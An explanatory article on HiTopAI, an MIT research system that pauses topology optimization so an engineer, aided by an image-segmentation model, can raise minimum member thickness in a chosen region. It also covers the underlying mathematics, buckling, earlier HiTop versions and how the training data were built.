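# HiTopAI, MIT's AI copilot for structural design

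## What did MIT present, and what is topology optimization?

HiTopAI is a research system for designing load-bearing structures. It builds on topology optimization, in which an algorithm computes where in a given space to put a limited amount of material so that the structure performs best. Normally an engineer sets up the calculation and sees only the finished design. HiTopAI stops partway, suggests a region of the unfinished design that the engineer may want to change, and redesigns the structure using the engineer's answer.

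The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced the system on 13 November 2026 in *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026), and the research is published in an open-access paper in the journal *Communications Engineering*. The lead author, Dat Ha, finished a doctorate in civil and environmental engineering at MIT this year and now works as a structural designer at the firm LeMessurier. The senior author, Josephine Carstensen, is an associate professor in the same department. The other authors are MIT professors Markus Buehler and Faez Ahmed, and Ferdous Alam, a former MIT postdoc now at Georgia Tech. The team had already described the system in a January preprint, *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026), whose figures may differ from those in the journal version.

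In the preprint, a session begins like any other topology optimization, with the engineer describing the problem and the algorithm starting to design. After 50 rounds of calculation, when a rough layout has appeared, the algorithm pauses. A trained image model then draws an ellipse around the part of the layout that it predicts the engineer will want thicker. The engineer accepts, adjusts or rejects the ellipse and sets a larger minimum thickness for whatever lies inside. The algorithm then reruns the design with that requirement.

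Ha and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They report encouraging examples, including a bracket whose buckling load rose 39% with 15 seconds of extra design time, but they leave studies with practising engineers and formal comparisons with other methods to future work. The AI part of the system is a trained model that only proposes a region. It changes neither the goal of the calculation nor its limits, so it cannot improve a design by itself. The underlying topology optimization does all the structural work and uses no machine learning.

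### From an empty space to an equation

An engineer designing a bracket by hand usually picks a layout first, say two struts and a cross-piece, and then works out how thick each part must be. In topology optimization, the engineer doesn't choose the layout and specifies only the space the structure may occupy (the design space), the forces that will act on it (the loads), the places where something holds it up (the supports), and how much material is available. Engineers usually give the amount of material as a volume fraction, the share of the design space that material may fill.

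*Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2018) includes a small example that reappears in the work that led to HiTopAI. The design space is an upright rectangle. Two pins hold its left side, one high and one low, and a load pulls down at the middle of its right side. Material may fill 20% of the area. The task is to find the shape that carries the load with the least movement.

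To answer that, a computer has to predict how any candidate shape will bend. It uses the finite element method, which divides the space into many small pieces, here squares, that each behave simply. Neighbouring squares share corner points, so when one square moves it pulls on the next, and the computer has to solve for the movements of all the corner points at once. Ferrari and Sigmund's rectangle is 90 squares wide and 210 high, which makes 18,900 squares and about 38,400 unknown movements, since each corner point can move both horizontally and vertically.

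Each square, or element, gets a density between 0 (void) and 1 (solid). The standard design problem is then:

minimize c = UᵀKU

subject to KU = F, V/V₀ = f, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

F is the list of forces at the corner points, nearly all of them zero because the load acts in only one place. U is the list of resulting movements. K is the stiffness matrix, a table of numbers that links the two and depends on where the material is. The equation KU = F is the law of a spring, force equals stiffness times stretch, written for thousands of connected points. It also expresses equilibrium, meaning that the structure's resistance balances the load everywhere. V is the volume of material in the design, V₀ is the volume of the design space, and f is the volume fraction. The vector x holds the design variables, one number per element, which the algorithm adjusts and uses to compute the densities.

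The quantity c is the compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under load. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. Because KU equals F, compliance is also UᵀF, which is movement times force, added up over the loaded points. For a single spring of stiffness k under a force F, the movement is F/k and the compliance is F²/k. A spring with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre stretches 2 millimetres under a force of 10 newtons, so its compliance is 20. Doubling the stiffness reduces the compliance to 10. With the load fixed, minimizing compliance makes the structure as stiff as possible where the load acts.

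The volume limit is what makes this a problem at all. Without it the stiffest answer would be to fill the whole space.

### Penalty, filter and projection

Each element in a real bracket is either metal or air, a density of one or zero. With 18,900 elements, there are 2 to the power of 18,900 possible combinations, a number about 5,690 digits long. Rozvany (2008) notes in *A critical review of established methods of structural topology optimization* that direct search takes far too much computation at such sizes, and that the practical alternative is to let densities vary continuously. An algorithm can then compute whether a little more material would help at each element, and adjust all the densities at once to improve the design.

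The price of this freedom is grey. If stiffness rises in proportion to density, the best design consists mostly of elements that are neither solid nor void, and nobody can cut that out of a steel plate. The usual remedy makes intermediate densities a bad bargain. In the preprint the stiffness E of an element with density ρ is

E = Eₘᵢₙ + ρᵖ(E₀ − Eₘᵢₙ)

where E₀ is the stiffness of solid material, set to 1, and the penalty exponent p is 3. Eₘᵢₙ is one billionth, a trace of stiffness that keeps the equations solvable where there is no material. At density 0.5 the stiffness is 0.5³, or 0.125: the element uses half the material and delivers an eighth of the stiffness. Suppose two elements side by side share a load and there is enough material to fill one of them. Filling one and emptying the other gives a combined stiffness of 1. Spreading the material evenly gives 0.125 twice, or 0.25. The minimization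 therefore drives elements towards solid or void without any explicit rule that they must be one or the other.

This scheme is called SIMP, for Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization. Rozvany traces the power law to a 1989 paper by Martin Bendsøe and the wider search for optimal layouts to the Australian inventor Michell, who worked out the lightest possible trusses in 1904. Penalization creates many local optima, which are designs that no small change can improve, and a run may settle on any of them. The unpenalized stiffness problem has a single best value and no inferior local optima, so Rozvany's group began with p = 1 and raised it in small steps to stay near the true optimum. In the preprint, p stays at 3 throughout, which is simpler and gives a good design, but not necessarily the best one.

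A second defect appears if the algorithm sets each element's density independently. The design develops checkerboards, which are patches where solid squares touch only at their corners. In a real part, each of these corners would act as a hinge. Rozvany explains that the pattern is an error in the finite element calculation, which overestimates the stiffness of the corner contacts.

A filter cures this by averaging. Each element takes a weighted mean of the design variables around it, out to a distance called the filter radius, rₘᵢₙ:

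x̃ₑ = Σ Hₑᵢxᵢ / Σ Hₑᵢ, with Hₑᵢ = max(0, rₘᵢₙ − distance between e and i)

With a filter radius of 1.5 element widths, each element's new value is a weighted average in which its own value has weight 1.5, its four direct neighbours have weight 0.5 each, and its four diagonal neighbours have about 0.09 each. A lone solid element in an empty region therefore gets a value of only 0.39, and its direct neighbours get 0.13. This blurs out detail finer than the radius, which prevents checkerboards and, more usefully, lets the engineer control thickness. A larger radius makes parts thicker but the design less stiff for the same amount of material, because the algorithm can no longer use fine members. In *Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, the paper that introduced HiTopAI's predecessor, Ha and Carstensen (2023) designed the same beam with radii of 3.2 and 9.6, and the compliance rose from 94.6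 to 102.7, or about 9%.

Blurring brings some of the grey back. *Density and Level Set-XFEM Schemes for Topology Optimization of 3-D Structures* (2014) describes the trade plainly: the filter prevents small features, typically at the cost of intermediate densities along the edges of the parts. So a last operation, the projection, pushes the filtered values back towards 0 and 1:

ρ = [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(x̃ − η))] / [tanh(βη) + tanh(β(1 − η))]

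Tanh is a smooth S-shaped step. The threshold η sets where the step falls and β sets how steep it is, with values of 0.5 and 25 in the preprint. With those settings, and the penalty applied afterwards, filtered values turn into stiffness as follows.

| Filtered value | Density after projection | Share of solid stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
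| 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The step needs to have a slope everywhere because the algorithm uses slopes to adjust the design. A true on-off switch would provide no useful slope.

Under the preprint's formula, the radius acts more as a strong preference for thick members than as an exact minimum width. According to the preprint, it enforces a minimum size because one fully dense design variable turns its whole neighbourhood solid. That is true of the projection in the 2023 paper, which sends almost any value above zero towards 1, so the lone element from the example above and its four direct neighbours would all end up above 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the same element ends up at 0.004 and disappears. A larger radius still wipes out thin members, which is all that HiTopAI needs.

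Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, fit the whole method into 99 lines of teaching code, and their loop shows how the pieces connect. It starts from a uniform grey, with the permitted material spread evenly, and repeats these steps:

1. Filter and project the design variables to get the densities.
2. Turn densities into stiffnesses with the penalty, assemble K and solve KU = F for the movements.
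3. Compute how much the compliance would change if each element gained a little material.
4. Shift material towards the elements where it helps most, within a cap on the change per round and without exceeding the volume limit.

The third step is cheaper than it sounds. The change in compliance for element e is

∂c/∂ρₑ = −pρₑᵖ⁻¹(E₀ − Eₘᵢₙ)uₑᵀk₀uₑ

where uₑ holds the movements of that element's corners and k₀ is the stiffness table of one solid element. Everything in it is already known from the second step. The sign is negative because extra material always stiffens the structure, and the size depends on how hard the element is straining. Material therefore drifts from idle regions to busy ones, and after some dozens of rounds bars and holes stand out.

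The teaching code handles the fourth step by, in effect, adjusting how strongly it discourages material use until the total matches the limit. HiTopAI instead uses the Method of Moving Asymptotes, a general-purpose optimizer from 1987. The rest of the recipe is still in use. *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization*, an August 2026 paper on designs that must tolerate small perturbations, combines a filter, a smooth projection and a penalty that it typically sets to 3.

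### Why a stiff design can buckle

For the upright rectangle with two pins, the procedure produces two identical bars that run from the pins and meet at the load. The upper bar is in tension and the lower one is in compression. Both carry the same amount of force, so they get equal shares of the material. The design is an excellent solution to the compliance problem, but the lower bar is an obvious engineering weakness.

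The University of Arizona's *OPTI 222 Mechanical Design in Optical Engineering* (2016), a set of course notes, distinguishes stability from strength and stiffness. Strength determines whether the material can bear the stress, and stiffness determines how far the structure deforms. Stability is the ability to carry a load without a sudden change of shape. For example, a plastic ruler pressed down on its end shortens imperceptibly until, at some force, it buckles, bowing out sideways and giving way even though the plastic has not broken.

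For a slender column with hinged ends, the *Solid Mechanics Reference* gives the critical force by Euler's formula:

P = π²EI/L²

E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length of the column, and I is a measure of how its cross-section resists bending. For a rectangular section, I is the width times the cube of the thickness, divided by 12. The formula does not include the material's strength, a point also emphasized in University of Washington course notes.

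A strip of ordinary structural steel 300 millimetres long, 25 wide and 1 thick can take a pull of roughly 6,000 newtons before it yields, but when pushed from its ends it buckles at about 46 newtons, the weight of a full shopping basket. Doubling the thickness doubles the material and the stiffness along the strip, but multiplies the buckling load by eight. Halving the unsupported length multiplies the buckling load by four. Thickening one compressed member can therefore increase stability far more than stiffness, which is why HiTopAI can affect buckling even though it only lets the engineer control minimum thickness.

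Compliance doesn't capture the risk of buckling. Reversing the load changes F to −F and flips the sign of every movement in U, but leaves the product UᵀKU unchanged. A bar under tension therefore contributes as much to c as an identical bar under equal compression, so minimizing c doesn't distinguish between them. It doesn't discourage slender bars either, because a bar's stiffness along its length depends on its cross-sectional area, whatever the shape, while its resistance to buckling falls sharply as it gets thinner. Low volume fractions increase the risk, since spreading less material over the same distance makes the bars thinner.

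To find the buckling load of a finished design, engineers commonly solve a second problem on the same grid:

(K + λK_σ)φ = 0

The stress stiffness matrix, K_σ, describes how the forces already in the structure stiffen or soften it against sideways movement. Tension stiffens it, as in a guitar string, and compression softens it. λ multiplies the load, and at its smallest positive solution the softening cancels the structure's own stiffness and the structure buckles into the shape φ. For the two-bar design, Ferrari and Sigmund found that the four buckling shapes with the lowest buckling loads were all bending waves in the lower bar. When they required a higher buckling load, the optimizer thinned the upper bar and spread the lower one into a small truss, which made the design somewhat less stiff.

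This linear analysis is an approximation. Ferrari and Sigmund acknowledge that engineers have long criticized it as too simple for many structures, and that a nonlinear calculation, which follows the structure as it deforms, is usually more appropriate but takes far more computation. Coarse grids add to the error by making structures seem safer than they are. When Ferrari and Sigmund modelled a plain compressed column with 10 by 4 elements of the most common type, the computed buckling load was almost 50% too high. HiTopAI's developers report percentage gains in linear buckling load, which are good evidence that one design is more stable than another but weaker evidence of how much load either would carry in practice.

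### Where engineers use it

In 2008 Rozvany described topology optimization as increasingly popular in the car, aerospace and heavy industries, partly because commercial engineering software had adopted it. Ha and colleagues cite aircraft weight savings of up to 64%, a suspension part for a racing sidecar, and antennas with up to 250% more bandwidth. As the antennas show, the objective need not be stiffness, because the same method works for any property that a computer can simulate and differentiate.

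Buildings and bridges lag behind in the use of topology optimization, although the potential savings are large. Ha and colleagues cite studies that cut the concrete in reinforced concrete construction by at least 25 to 30%. In *Computer model could enable bridges and buildings that use less material*, a June article on other work from Carstensen's group, Winn (2026) puts the reduction in material at as much as 90% in some cases, but reports that the technique's users are mostly researchers working on applications such as 3D printing. The algorithm's designs are often hard to build on time and within budget, and distrust among engineers also limits its use. The November announcement gives a typical example of an impractical design, in which eight or more beams meet at a single point. The compliance problem does not discourage such a joint, so an engineer using the classic method discovers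 it when the run is over, and must then change the set-up and start again.

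## How could an engineer steer the algorithm before the copilot existed?

An engineer who dislikes the result of an ordinary run can also edit the finished shape by hand instead of starting again. Ha and colleagues quote a designer who doubted that some members were thick enough and made them thicker. They also cite studies showing that such edits can make an optimized design perform worse.

In 2023 Ha and Carstensen let the engineer intervene in the middle of the run. Their method, Human-Informed Topology Optimization (HiTop), is the base of HiTopAI. It shows the engineer a rough draft and lets them change only the minimum feature size, wherever the draft looks wrong. Ha and Carstensen intended it for people who need a better design quickly and have only a laptop, such as architects, small workshops, and engineers in war zones with unreliable internet. In MIT's news article on the method,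 *Integrating humans with AI in structural design*, Chandler reports that a basic two-dimensional version is free online. Despite the article's title, HiTop uses a conventional optimizer guided by a person and contains no machine learning.

Earlier methods already allowed human input or varied feature sizes locally. Ha and Carstensen acknowledge tools that generate several designs of similar performance and let the designer pick a favourite. They also cite a method by Amir and Lazarov that varies the minimum size automatically to keep stresses down, and another that lets the user decide, before the run, where the design should have a porous infill. With HiTop, the engineer instead gives input after 50 rounds of calculation, when the candidate members are on the screen. Before a run there are no members yet, so an engineer can hardly know which will turn out too thin.

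Feature size suited this purpose because an engineer can often judge its effect by eye. A thicker column resists buckling, and a rounder corner spreads stress. Control over feature size was also easy to implement, because density-based topology optimization already has a filter radius, and HiTop only has to let that radius vary from place to place.

### A pause and a rerun

A HiTop session, like one with HiTopAI, starts with the same filter radius everywhere and pauses after 50 rounds. Ha and Carstensen found by experiment that 50 rounds are usually enough to produce a layout a person can judge, but they warn that this may be too few with a very large starting radius or with different settings for the penalty, the projection or the optimizer's step limits. In the 2023 version, the penalty exponent starts at 3 and rises by 1 every 50 rounds, reaching 10 after 350. The engineer therefore sees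 the design less than a seventh of the way through a full run, when some members may still be grey.

During the pause, the engineer draws an ellipse on the picture of the draft. The software records the ellipse's centre, two half-widths and angle, finds every element whose centre lies inside, and assigns those elements a new radius. The engineer can draw several ellipses and set a radius for each. Carstensen described this to Chandler as the user saying "I'm not a fan of this region" and asking for larger or smaller features there. The result is a map with one radius per element. The filter works as before, except that the size of the neighbourhood it averages over can now differ from element to element.

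The algorithm then solves the compliance problem again with the new map, keeping the loads, supports and amount of material the same. If the engineer still dislikes the result, they can mark another region and repeat the process.

After the pause, HiTop discards the draft and starts again from material spread evenly over the design space, although Chandler describes the computer as resuming its design process. Ha and Carstensen tried resuming from the draft, but it didn't work well. By the time members were distinct enough for a person to judge, the optimizer was already near a local optimum, and it generally couldn't escape with the new size map.

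This is partly because the slope that the optimizer follows depends on each element's density. With the penalty exponent at 3, the slope's factor pρᵖ⁻¹ is 0.75 at density 0.5 and 0.0012 at density 0.02. For the same deformation, a little extra material therefore appears 625 times as valuable in the half-full element as in the nearly empty one. Once the draft has cleared out a region, adding a new member there appears to bring almost no benefit, even if a different layout would suit the new size limits better. A uniform grey start keeps all those layouts available.

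"Feedback during generation" thus means pausing the algorithm and rerunning it, and only the size map carries over to the rerun. The algorithm can then find a better layout, but nothing keeps the second design close to the one the engineer looked at. A member the engineer liked can move or disappear, and the ellipse stays in place even if the structure beneath it changes.

### Softening the edge of the ellipse

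If the minimum size jumps at the boundary of a region, the members that cross it also change thickness abruptly. Ha and Carstensen demonstrated this on a standard test beam, supported at both ends and loaded in the middle, with material filling half of its area. They required small features near midspan and features three times as large near the supports, and the members changed width abruptly where the two zones met. In a manufactured part, the resulting sharp corners could concentrate stress.

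They tried several ways of easing the change. The one they adopted is a smooth step:

r = r₁ + ½(r₂ − r₁)[1 − tanh((i − n/2)/s)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the small and large sizes, i counts elements along the modelled half of the beam, n is the number of elements in that half, and s controls how gradual the step is. The formula in the paper has r₂ as its first term. This must be a misprint, because it would give sizes from 9.6 to 16, but the maps run from 3.2 to 9.6. With s at 3, the required size is 6.4 at the halfway point, about 8.8 three elements to one side and about 4.0 three elements to the other.

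| Minimum feature size along the beam | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 3.2 everywhere | 94.6 |
| Sudden step between 3.2 and 9.6 | 98.0 |
| Straight ramp between 3.2 and 9.6 | 99.3 |
| Smooth step, s = 3 | 99.62 |
| Smooth step, s = 10 | 99.25 |
| Smooth step, s = 20 | 98.86 |
| 9.6 everywhere | 102.7 |

The smooth step gives a compliance 1 to 2% worse than the sudden step does. The steepest of the three smooth steps is the most like the sudden step, yet its result is the furthest from the sudden step's. Differences this small may depend more on which local optimum each run reached than on the shape of the step.

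HiTop applies the idea to an ellipse by drawing smaller ellipses inside it with the same centre and angle. The engineer chooses how many. With two inner ellipses, the map has four zones: the original size outside, two rings of intermediate size, and the full new size in the core. The whole transition lies inside the engineer's ellipse, so the new requirement applies in full only near the middle. An engineer who wants to thicken a member along its whole length has to draw the ellipse larger than the member.

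### Thicker, fused or gone

The engineer sets a requirement but can't control how the algorithm meets it. With the 2023 version's projection, the thinnest possible member is about twice as wide as the filter radius. Raising the radius around a thin member therefore forces the algorithm to change it, and Ha and Carstensen show the algorithm thickening the member, merging it with a neighbour or removing it.

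In their beam example, the algorithm removed a thin member after the engineer changed the radius around it. The modelled half of the beam was 240 elements long and 80 high, with a starting radius of 3.2. The engineer drew an ellipse of about 30 by 18 elements around the member and doubled the radius there to 6.4. Any member in the core of the ellipse then had to be nearly 13 elements wide, which is most of the ellipse's shorter dimension. Putting material there became inefficient, so the algorithm used it for another member that had been only partly formed in the draft. The final compliance was 98.3, about 4% above the 94.6 that the same beam reached with a radius of 3.2 throughout.

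An engineer who asks for a thicker member may find that the algorithm has removed it instead. If the engineer was worried that a thin strut would fail first, removing it also addresses that concern, provided the remaining members can carry its share of the load. The compliance calculation checks that the new design is stiff, but not whether another member is now likely to fail first.

The other two responses appeared in a cantilever, a beam held at one end, on a grid of 192 by 120 elements with 30% of the area filled. In one run, the engineer raised the radius from 4.8 to 12.8 around a single member. The algorithm thickened that member and slightly thinned the rest of the structure to compensate, without visibly changing the layout. In another run, the radius started at 2.4, which produced a draft with finer members. The engineer raised it to 6.4 around two of them, and the algorithm fused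 them into one.

Fusing members makes sense when material is limited. Suppose two parallel members are each 5 elements wide and the new minimum is 10. Widening both to 10 would double the material they use, while a single member 10 wide uses as much as the original pair and is just as stiff along its length. In a similar case in Ha and colleagues' preprint, the user raised the feature size from 1.5 to 3.0 around three thin members, and the algorithm replaced them with two thicker ones.

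Adding ellipses restricts the algorithm further and makes the structure less stiff. When the engineer marked all the compressed members of the finer cantilever, using four regions, the algorithm fused some and thickened others. Ha and Carstensen report that compliance was 30.9% higher than in the single-ellipse design, but the values they print beside the two designs, 64.9 and 75.9, differ by 17%. They give no compliance for the cantilever without ellipses, so it is unknown how much the first one reduced stiffness. In a separate test on a short cantilever, thickening the compressed member doubled the buckling load but made the structure much less stiff.

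The method also works in three dimensions, though drawing on a picture is harder there. Ha and Carstensen used a box instead of an ellipse to mark almost the entire lower half of a cantilever, and raised the radius inside it from 1.5 to 6. The lower members thickened, as intended. The change also reshaped the upper members, which the engineer had not marked. They grew wider, but the algorithm hollowed them out, so they used less material than the lower ones. The small radius still applied in the upper half and allowed thin walls.

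### Rounding a corner

HiTop can apply the same control to empty space. If every void must be at least as large as a disc of a certain radius, inner corners can't curve more tightly than that disc, so they become rounded fillets.

Ha and Carstensen tried this on an L-shaped bracket, a square of 150 by 150 elements with the upper right part cut away. Stress concentrates at the inner corner of the L because the force has to turn around it. They fixed a few elements on each side of the corner as void, which gave the algorithm room to shape a fillet, and set the minimum void radius to 2 everywhere. At the pause, the engineer drew an ellipse around the corner and raised the minimum radius there to 4. The final design had a larger fillet and a lower peak in von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in all directions into one number that can be compared with the material's strength.

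The size of the stress reduction is uncertain. The paper's text gives 10.8%, but the maxima printed with the two stress plots are 1.48 and 1.11, a reduction of 25%. Ha and Carstensen don't explain the difference. The text may refer to a different measure of stress, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Both figures show a reduction, but they note that the larger fillet doesn't eliminate the stress concentration. The exact figure is also uncertain because the grid represents a fillet only 4 elements in radius as a staircase of squares, and the computed peak stress depends on those steps.

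The example does show why local control is useful. A radius of 4 throughout the bracket would have restricted every hole for the sake of one corner.

### From sizes to drawings

The first HiTop let engineers set only minimum sizes. *HiTop 2.0* (Schiffer, Ha and Carstensen, 2023) added maximum sizes for solid parts, which force the algorithm to split material into several thinner members instead of forming one thick one. Engineers may want this where a structure should survive the loss of a member, or where a thick part would be hard to manufacture. Schiffer and colleagues tested the combined controls on two- and three-dimensional problems and report that users could improve vibration or buckling properties, stress and energy absorption, even though the algorithm still minimized only compliance.

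Descriptions of the new version differ slightly. *TO-Agents* (2026), a paper on using several AI agents to match designs to people's preferences, lists minimum and maximum sizes for both solids and voids. The developers' later summary omits the maximum size for voids.

An architect who wants a particular shape in a beam can't get it by making members thicker. *Integrating Topology Optimization and Aesthetic Design Preferences through Interactive User-Sketched Input* (Schiffer, Ha and Carstensen, 2024) describes a method that lets the user draw the shape. Its example is a flower near the tip of a long cantilever, on a grid of 300 by 100 elements with 40% of the area filled. The algorithm again runs for 50 rounds, then pauses for the user to supply a drawing and mark where it should go.

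They tested two ways of using the drawing. In the simpler one, the software fixes every element in the marked region as solid or void to match the drawing, and the algorithm optimizes only the rest. The flower came out exactly as drawn, but the compliance rose 12%, from 216.8 for the plain cantilever to 242.1. The tip lost its symmetry, and some grey remained around the flower's edges. The user also has to draw the points where the flower joins the structure, but at round 50 can't know where the surrounding members will end up.

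The other way treats the drawing as a constraint with some slack. For each element e in the marked region, the algorithm computes

Dₑ = average of (ρ − α)² over the elements around e

where ρ is the density in the design and α the density in the drawing. If a quarter of the surrounding elements are solid where the drawing is empty, or the reverse, and all the others match, Dₑ is 0.25. The average of Dₑ over the region must stay below a limit that the user can tighten or loosen. With this constraint the algorithm altered the flower slightly to help it carry load, and the compliance was 233.0, only 7% above the plain design. Schiffer (2024), in *Embedding engineering intuition into computational design through interactive topology optimization*, a master's-level thesis at MIT supervised by Carstensen, also uses drawn patterns as infill for regions of a structure and tests the approach on 3D-printed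 beams.

Unlike the first HiTop, the sketching method resumes the run after the pause. It can do so because the software sets the densities in the marked region to match the drawing, so the optimizer doesn't have to reach the new shape by following gradients from the old one. Changing a size limit doesn't give the optimizer a new shape to start from.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues took direct editing further in *Interactive Design Under the Multi-Framework of Topology Optimization with Human Intervention* (2024). Their software reduces the draft to a skeleton of lines and fits a bar to each piece. The engineer can then delete, move, resize or add bars. When the run resumes, the optimizer must keep each new bar solid and unchanged, and leave the space of each deleted bar empty. In one test, on a short two-bar cantilever, the engineer replaced the lower, compressed bar with another slightly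 higher up. The buckling load rose 19% and the compliance 4%, and the whole process took less than a minute.

Direct editing is more predictable than HiTop because a deleted member stays deleted, but it requires the engineer to know what a better layout would be. With HiTop, the engineer only has to recognize that something looks wrong, and the algorithm works out the fix.

### The trouble with choosing a region

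Recognizing what looks wrong turned out to be hard. Ha and Carstensen, who developed the method, admit that in their own experiments, finding a region that improved the structure was "not always a trivial task", especially in complex designs, and that a poor choice can make the design worse. An engineer with less experience of topology optimization would presumably struggle more.

When HiTop pauses, the engineer can see where the material is, but not how heavily each part is loaded or which would buckle first. The algorithm may thicken, merge or remove the member they mark, and they can't predict which it will do. The optimizer also doesn't target the property that prompted the change. If the engineer is worried about buckling, for example, the rerun still minimizes compliance, so any gain in buckling load depends on whether they picked the right place and size.

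The engineer can only find out by trying. Each attempt means solving the whole problem again from uniform material, then running a separate analysis if the engineer wants to know the stress or the buckling load. Carstensen told Chandler that 10 minutes with HiTop could produce something much better than the starting design, while a more rigorous method would need several hours. HiTop saves less time when the engineer repeatedly guesses wrong, and Ha and colleagues report that users of the original method often need several trials to identify the right region.

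Ha and Carstensen recommended giving the engineer more information at the pause, such as a map of the stresses, the shape in which the draft would buckle, or a simulation of how easily it could be made. The engineer could then choose a region based on the draft's mechanics, but each decision would require an extra calculation first. For HiTopAI, the team instead trained a model to propose the region from the picture of the draft.

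## How does the copilot decide which region to show?

When an engineer draws an ellipse in HiTop, the ellipse divides the draft's material into inside and outside. Ha and colleagues therefore treat predicting the engineer's choice as image segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel of a picture as inside or outside a region of interest. Their model takes only the picture of the draft as input and scores each pixel by how likely it is to lie in the region the engineer would mark. A short routine then turns the scores into an ellipse.

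Segmentation has long been used in medicine, and the team adapted a network first used to trace nerve cells in electron microscope images. Both tasks require the software to find the exact boundaries of the relevant shapes. Segmentation also suits HiTop because it outputs a region, which the engineer can correct like one they selected themselves.

The copilot chooses a region on the assumption that whoever marks one wants thicker members there. Ha and colleagues call this a significant simplification. The model does not account for an engineer who wants thinner members or a different layout.

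To learn the task, the network needed many examples, each pairing a picture of a design with a mask that shows the correct region. Public collections of optimized designs existed, but nobody had recorded which regions engineers would change, so the team wrote a program to mark the regions.

### Thirty thousand ready-made designs

The designs come from an earlier MIT project, TopoDiff. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization*, Mazé and Ahmed (2022) trained a model to produce optimized structures directly from a description of the problem, and published the designs they had computed to train it. HiTopAI, which Ahmed also worked on, uses 30,000 of these designs but not the TopoDiff model.

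Mazé and Ahmed made each design by choosing conditions at random and running a conventional SIMP program. The volume fraction lies between 30 and 50%, in steps of 2 percentage points. The supports follow one of 42 arrangements, and a load acts at a random unsupported point on the edge, in a direction that is a multiple of 30 degrees. Each design is a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Ha and colleagues mention two other public collections, one with 400,000 designs but only four arrangements of supports, and one with 10,000 designs on a coarser grid of 40 by 40.

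The TopoDiff collection leaves out the sparse structures that are most likely to buckle. For instance, Ferrari and Sigmund's two-bar design fills 20% of its space, less than any design in the collection. The collection's pictures also show finished designs, whereas HiTopAI gives its network a draft from round 50.

Mazé and Ahmed supply a picture of each TopoDiff design, along with its loads and maps of stress and strain energy calculated for a design space completely filled with material. HiTopAI's network uses only the picture. If the load on the two-bar design pulled up instead of down, the upper bar would be at risk of buckling instead of the lower one, but the picture would stay the same. No network can therefore determine from the picture alone which bar is at risk.

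### Turning a picture into members and nodes

A picture of a design is a grid of dark and light squares, so a program has to work out where the members are before it can find the longest one. Skeletonization does this by reducing the solid shape to a graph, a set of nodes joined by lines.

The 2019 paper *Characterization of fracture in topology-optimized bio-inspired networks* describes a simple version. Software thins each strut in the picture to a one-pixel line along its middle, then places a node wherever three or more struts meet and records each strut's average thickness.

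HiTopAI's developers started from a more elaborate procedure by Xia, Langelaar and Hendriks (2020), in *A critical evaluation of topology optimization results for strut-and-tie modeling*. Engineers sometimes plan the steel in reinforced concrete by imagining a truss inside it, and Xia and colleagues wanted to extract that truss automatically from an optimized layout. Their program works in five steps:

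1. Make every pixel either solid or void.
2. Peel pixels off the edges of the solid until only one-pixel lines remain, while keeping the load and support points in place.
3. Compare each remaining pixel and its eight neighbours with a set of patterns to find possible nodes.
4. Merge possible nodes that lie closer together than 5% of the design space's shortest side.
5. Find the holes that the lines enclose, go clockwise around each one, and join successive nodes with straight members.

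The procedure connects a node that borders no hole, such as a load point at the end of a bar, to a nearby node. Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on 28 layouts for three design problems. It worked on all of them, though they warned that it might fail on unusual shapes.

The TopoDiff designs were much harder to process. Ha and colleagues first had to enlarge the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels to make skeletonization stable. Enlarging a picture gives the thinning step more pixels to work with, though it adds no detail to the design. To remove designs without distinct parts, they then used image software to divide each picture into regions and dropped any design with fewer than three. This removed about 6,000 designs and left about 24,000.

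The original procedure also required someone to mark the load and support points by hand, which is impractical for thousands of pictures. The new version finds strips of material that touch the edge of the design space and puts a point at the middle of each strip. Even with this change, only 58.3% of the designs produced a fully connected graph. The other graphs were in separate pieces and left out important members.

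Further changes raised the share to 76.0%. One dealt with voids that are open to the edge of the picture. The original program builds connections by going around holes, but it did not detect these voids as separate areas, so members beside them could remain unconnected. The revised program closes off such voids by treating the edge of the design space as part of the boundary.

Another change improved how nodes merge. When two nodes merge, one keeps its position and takes over the other's members, which then run along new lines. The program draws these lines on the picture, measures how much of each passes through solid material, and keeps the node that gives the better fit. The rise from 58.3 to 76.0% saved roughly 4,250 of about 24,000 designs.

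Ha and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to difficult geometry or to flaws in the designs, such as loose pieces of material and checkerboard patches. They discarded every design whose graph was not fully connected. That test misses some errors, because a triangle of members stays connected even if the program overlooks one side. Xia and colleagues also point out that thinning and merging can shift the nodes, which changes the measured lengths. If two members are almost the same length, a small shift can change which one the program labels.

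### Two rules in place of an engineer

Once each design had a graph, the program could mark a synthetic selection, a region that stands in for one a person would have chosen. It chose these regions by two rules, and the team trained a separate network on the selections from each.

The first rule selects the longest member. The program draws an ellipse whose major axis is the member's length and whose minor axis is a third of that. The mask contains only the solid pixels inside the ellipse, because Ha and colleagues found that leaving out the void made the task cleaner. If another member crosses the ellipse, the mask includes part of that member too.

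The second rule selects the node that joins the most members and draws a circle around it, with a radius equal to the average length of those members. For example, three members of 30, 40 and 50 pixels give a radius of 40, and a complete circle of that size covers almost a third of the picture. Ties are likely because each node joins only a small number of members, but the mask shows only one node.

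In MIT's announcement, Winn describes feedback on aesthetics, performance and manufacturability, but the training data in the preprint contain no human feedback. At best, the two rules roughly stand in for performance and manufacturability, since a long member may buckle and a crowded joint is hard to make. Neither rule addresses aesthetics. Ha and colleagues chose the rules because they are easy to show in a picture, and note that the same procedure could mark the shortest or thinnest member instead.

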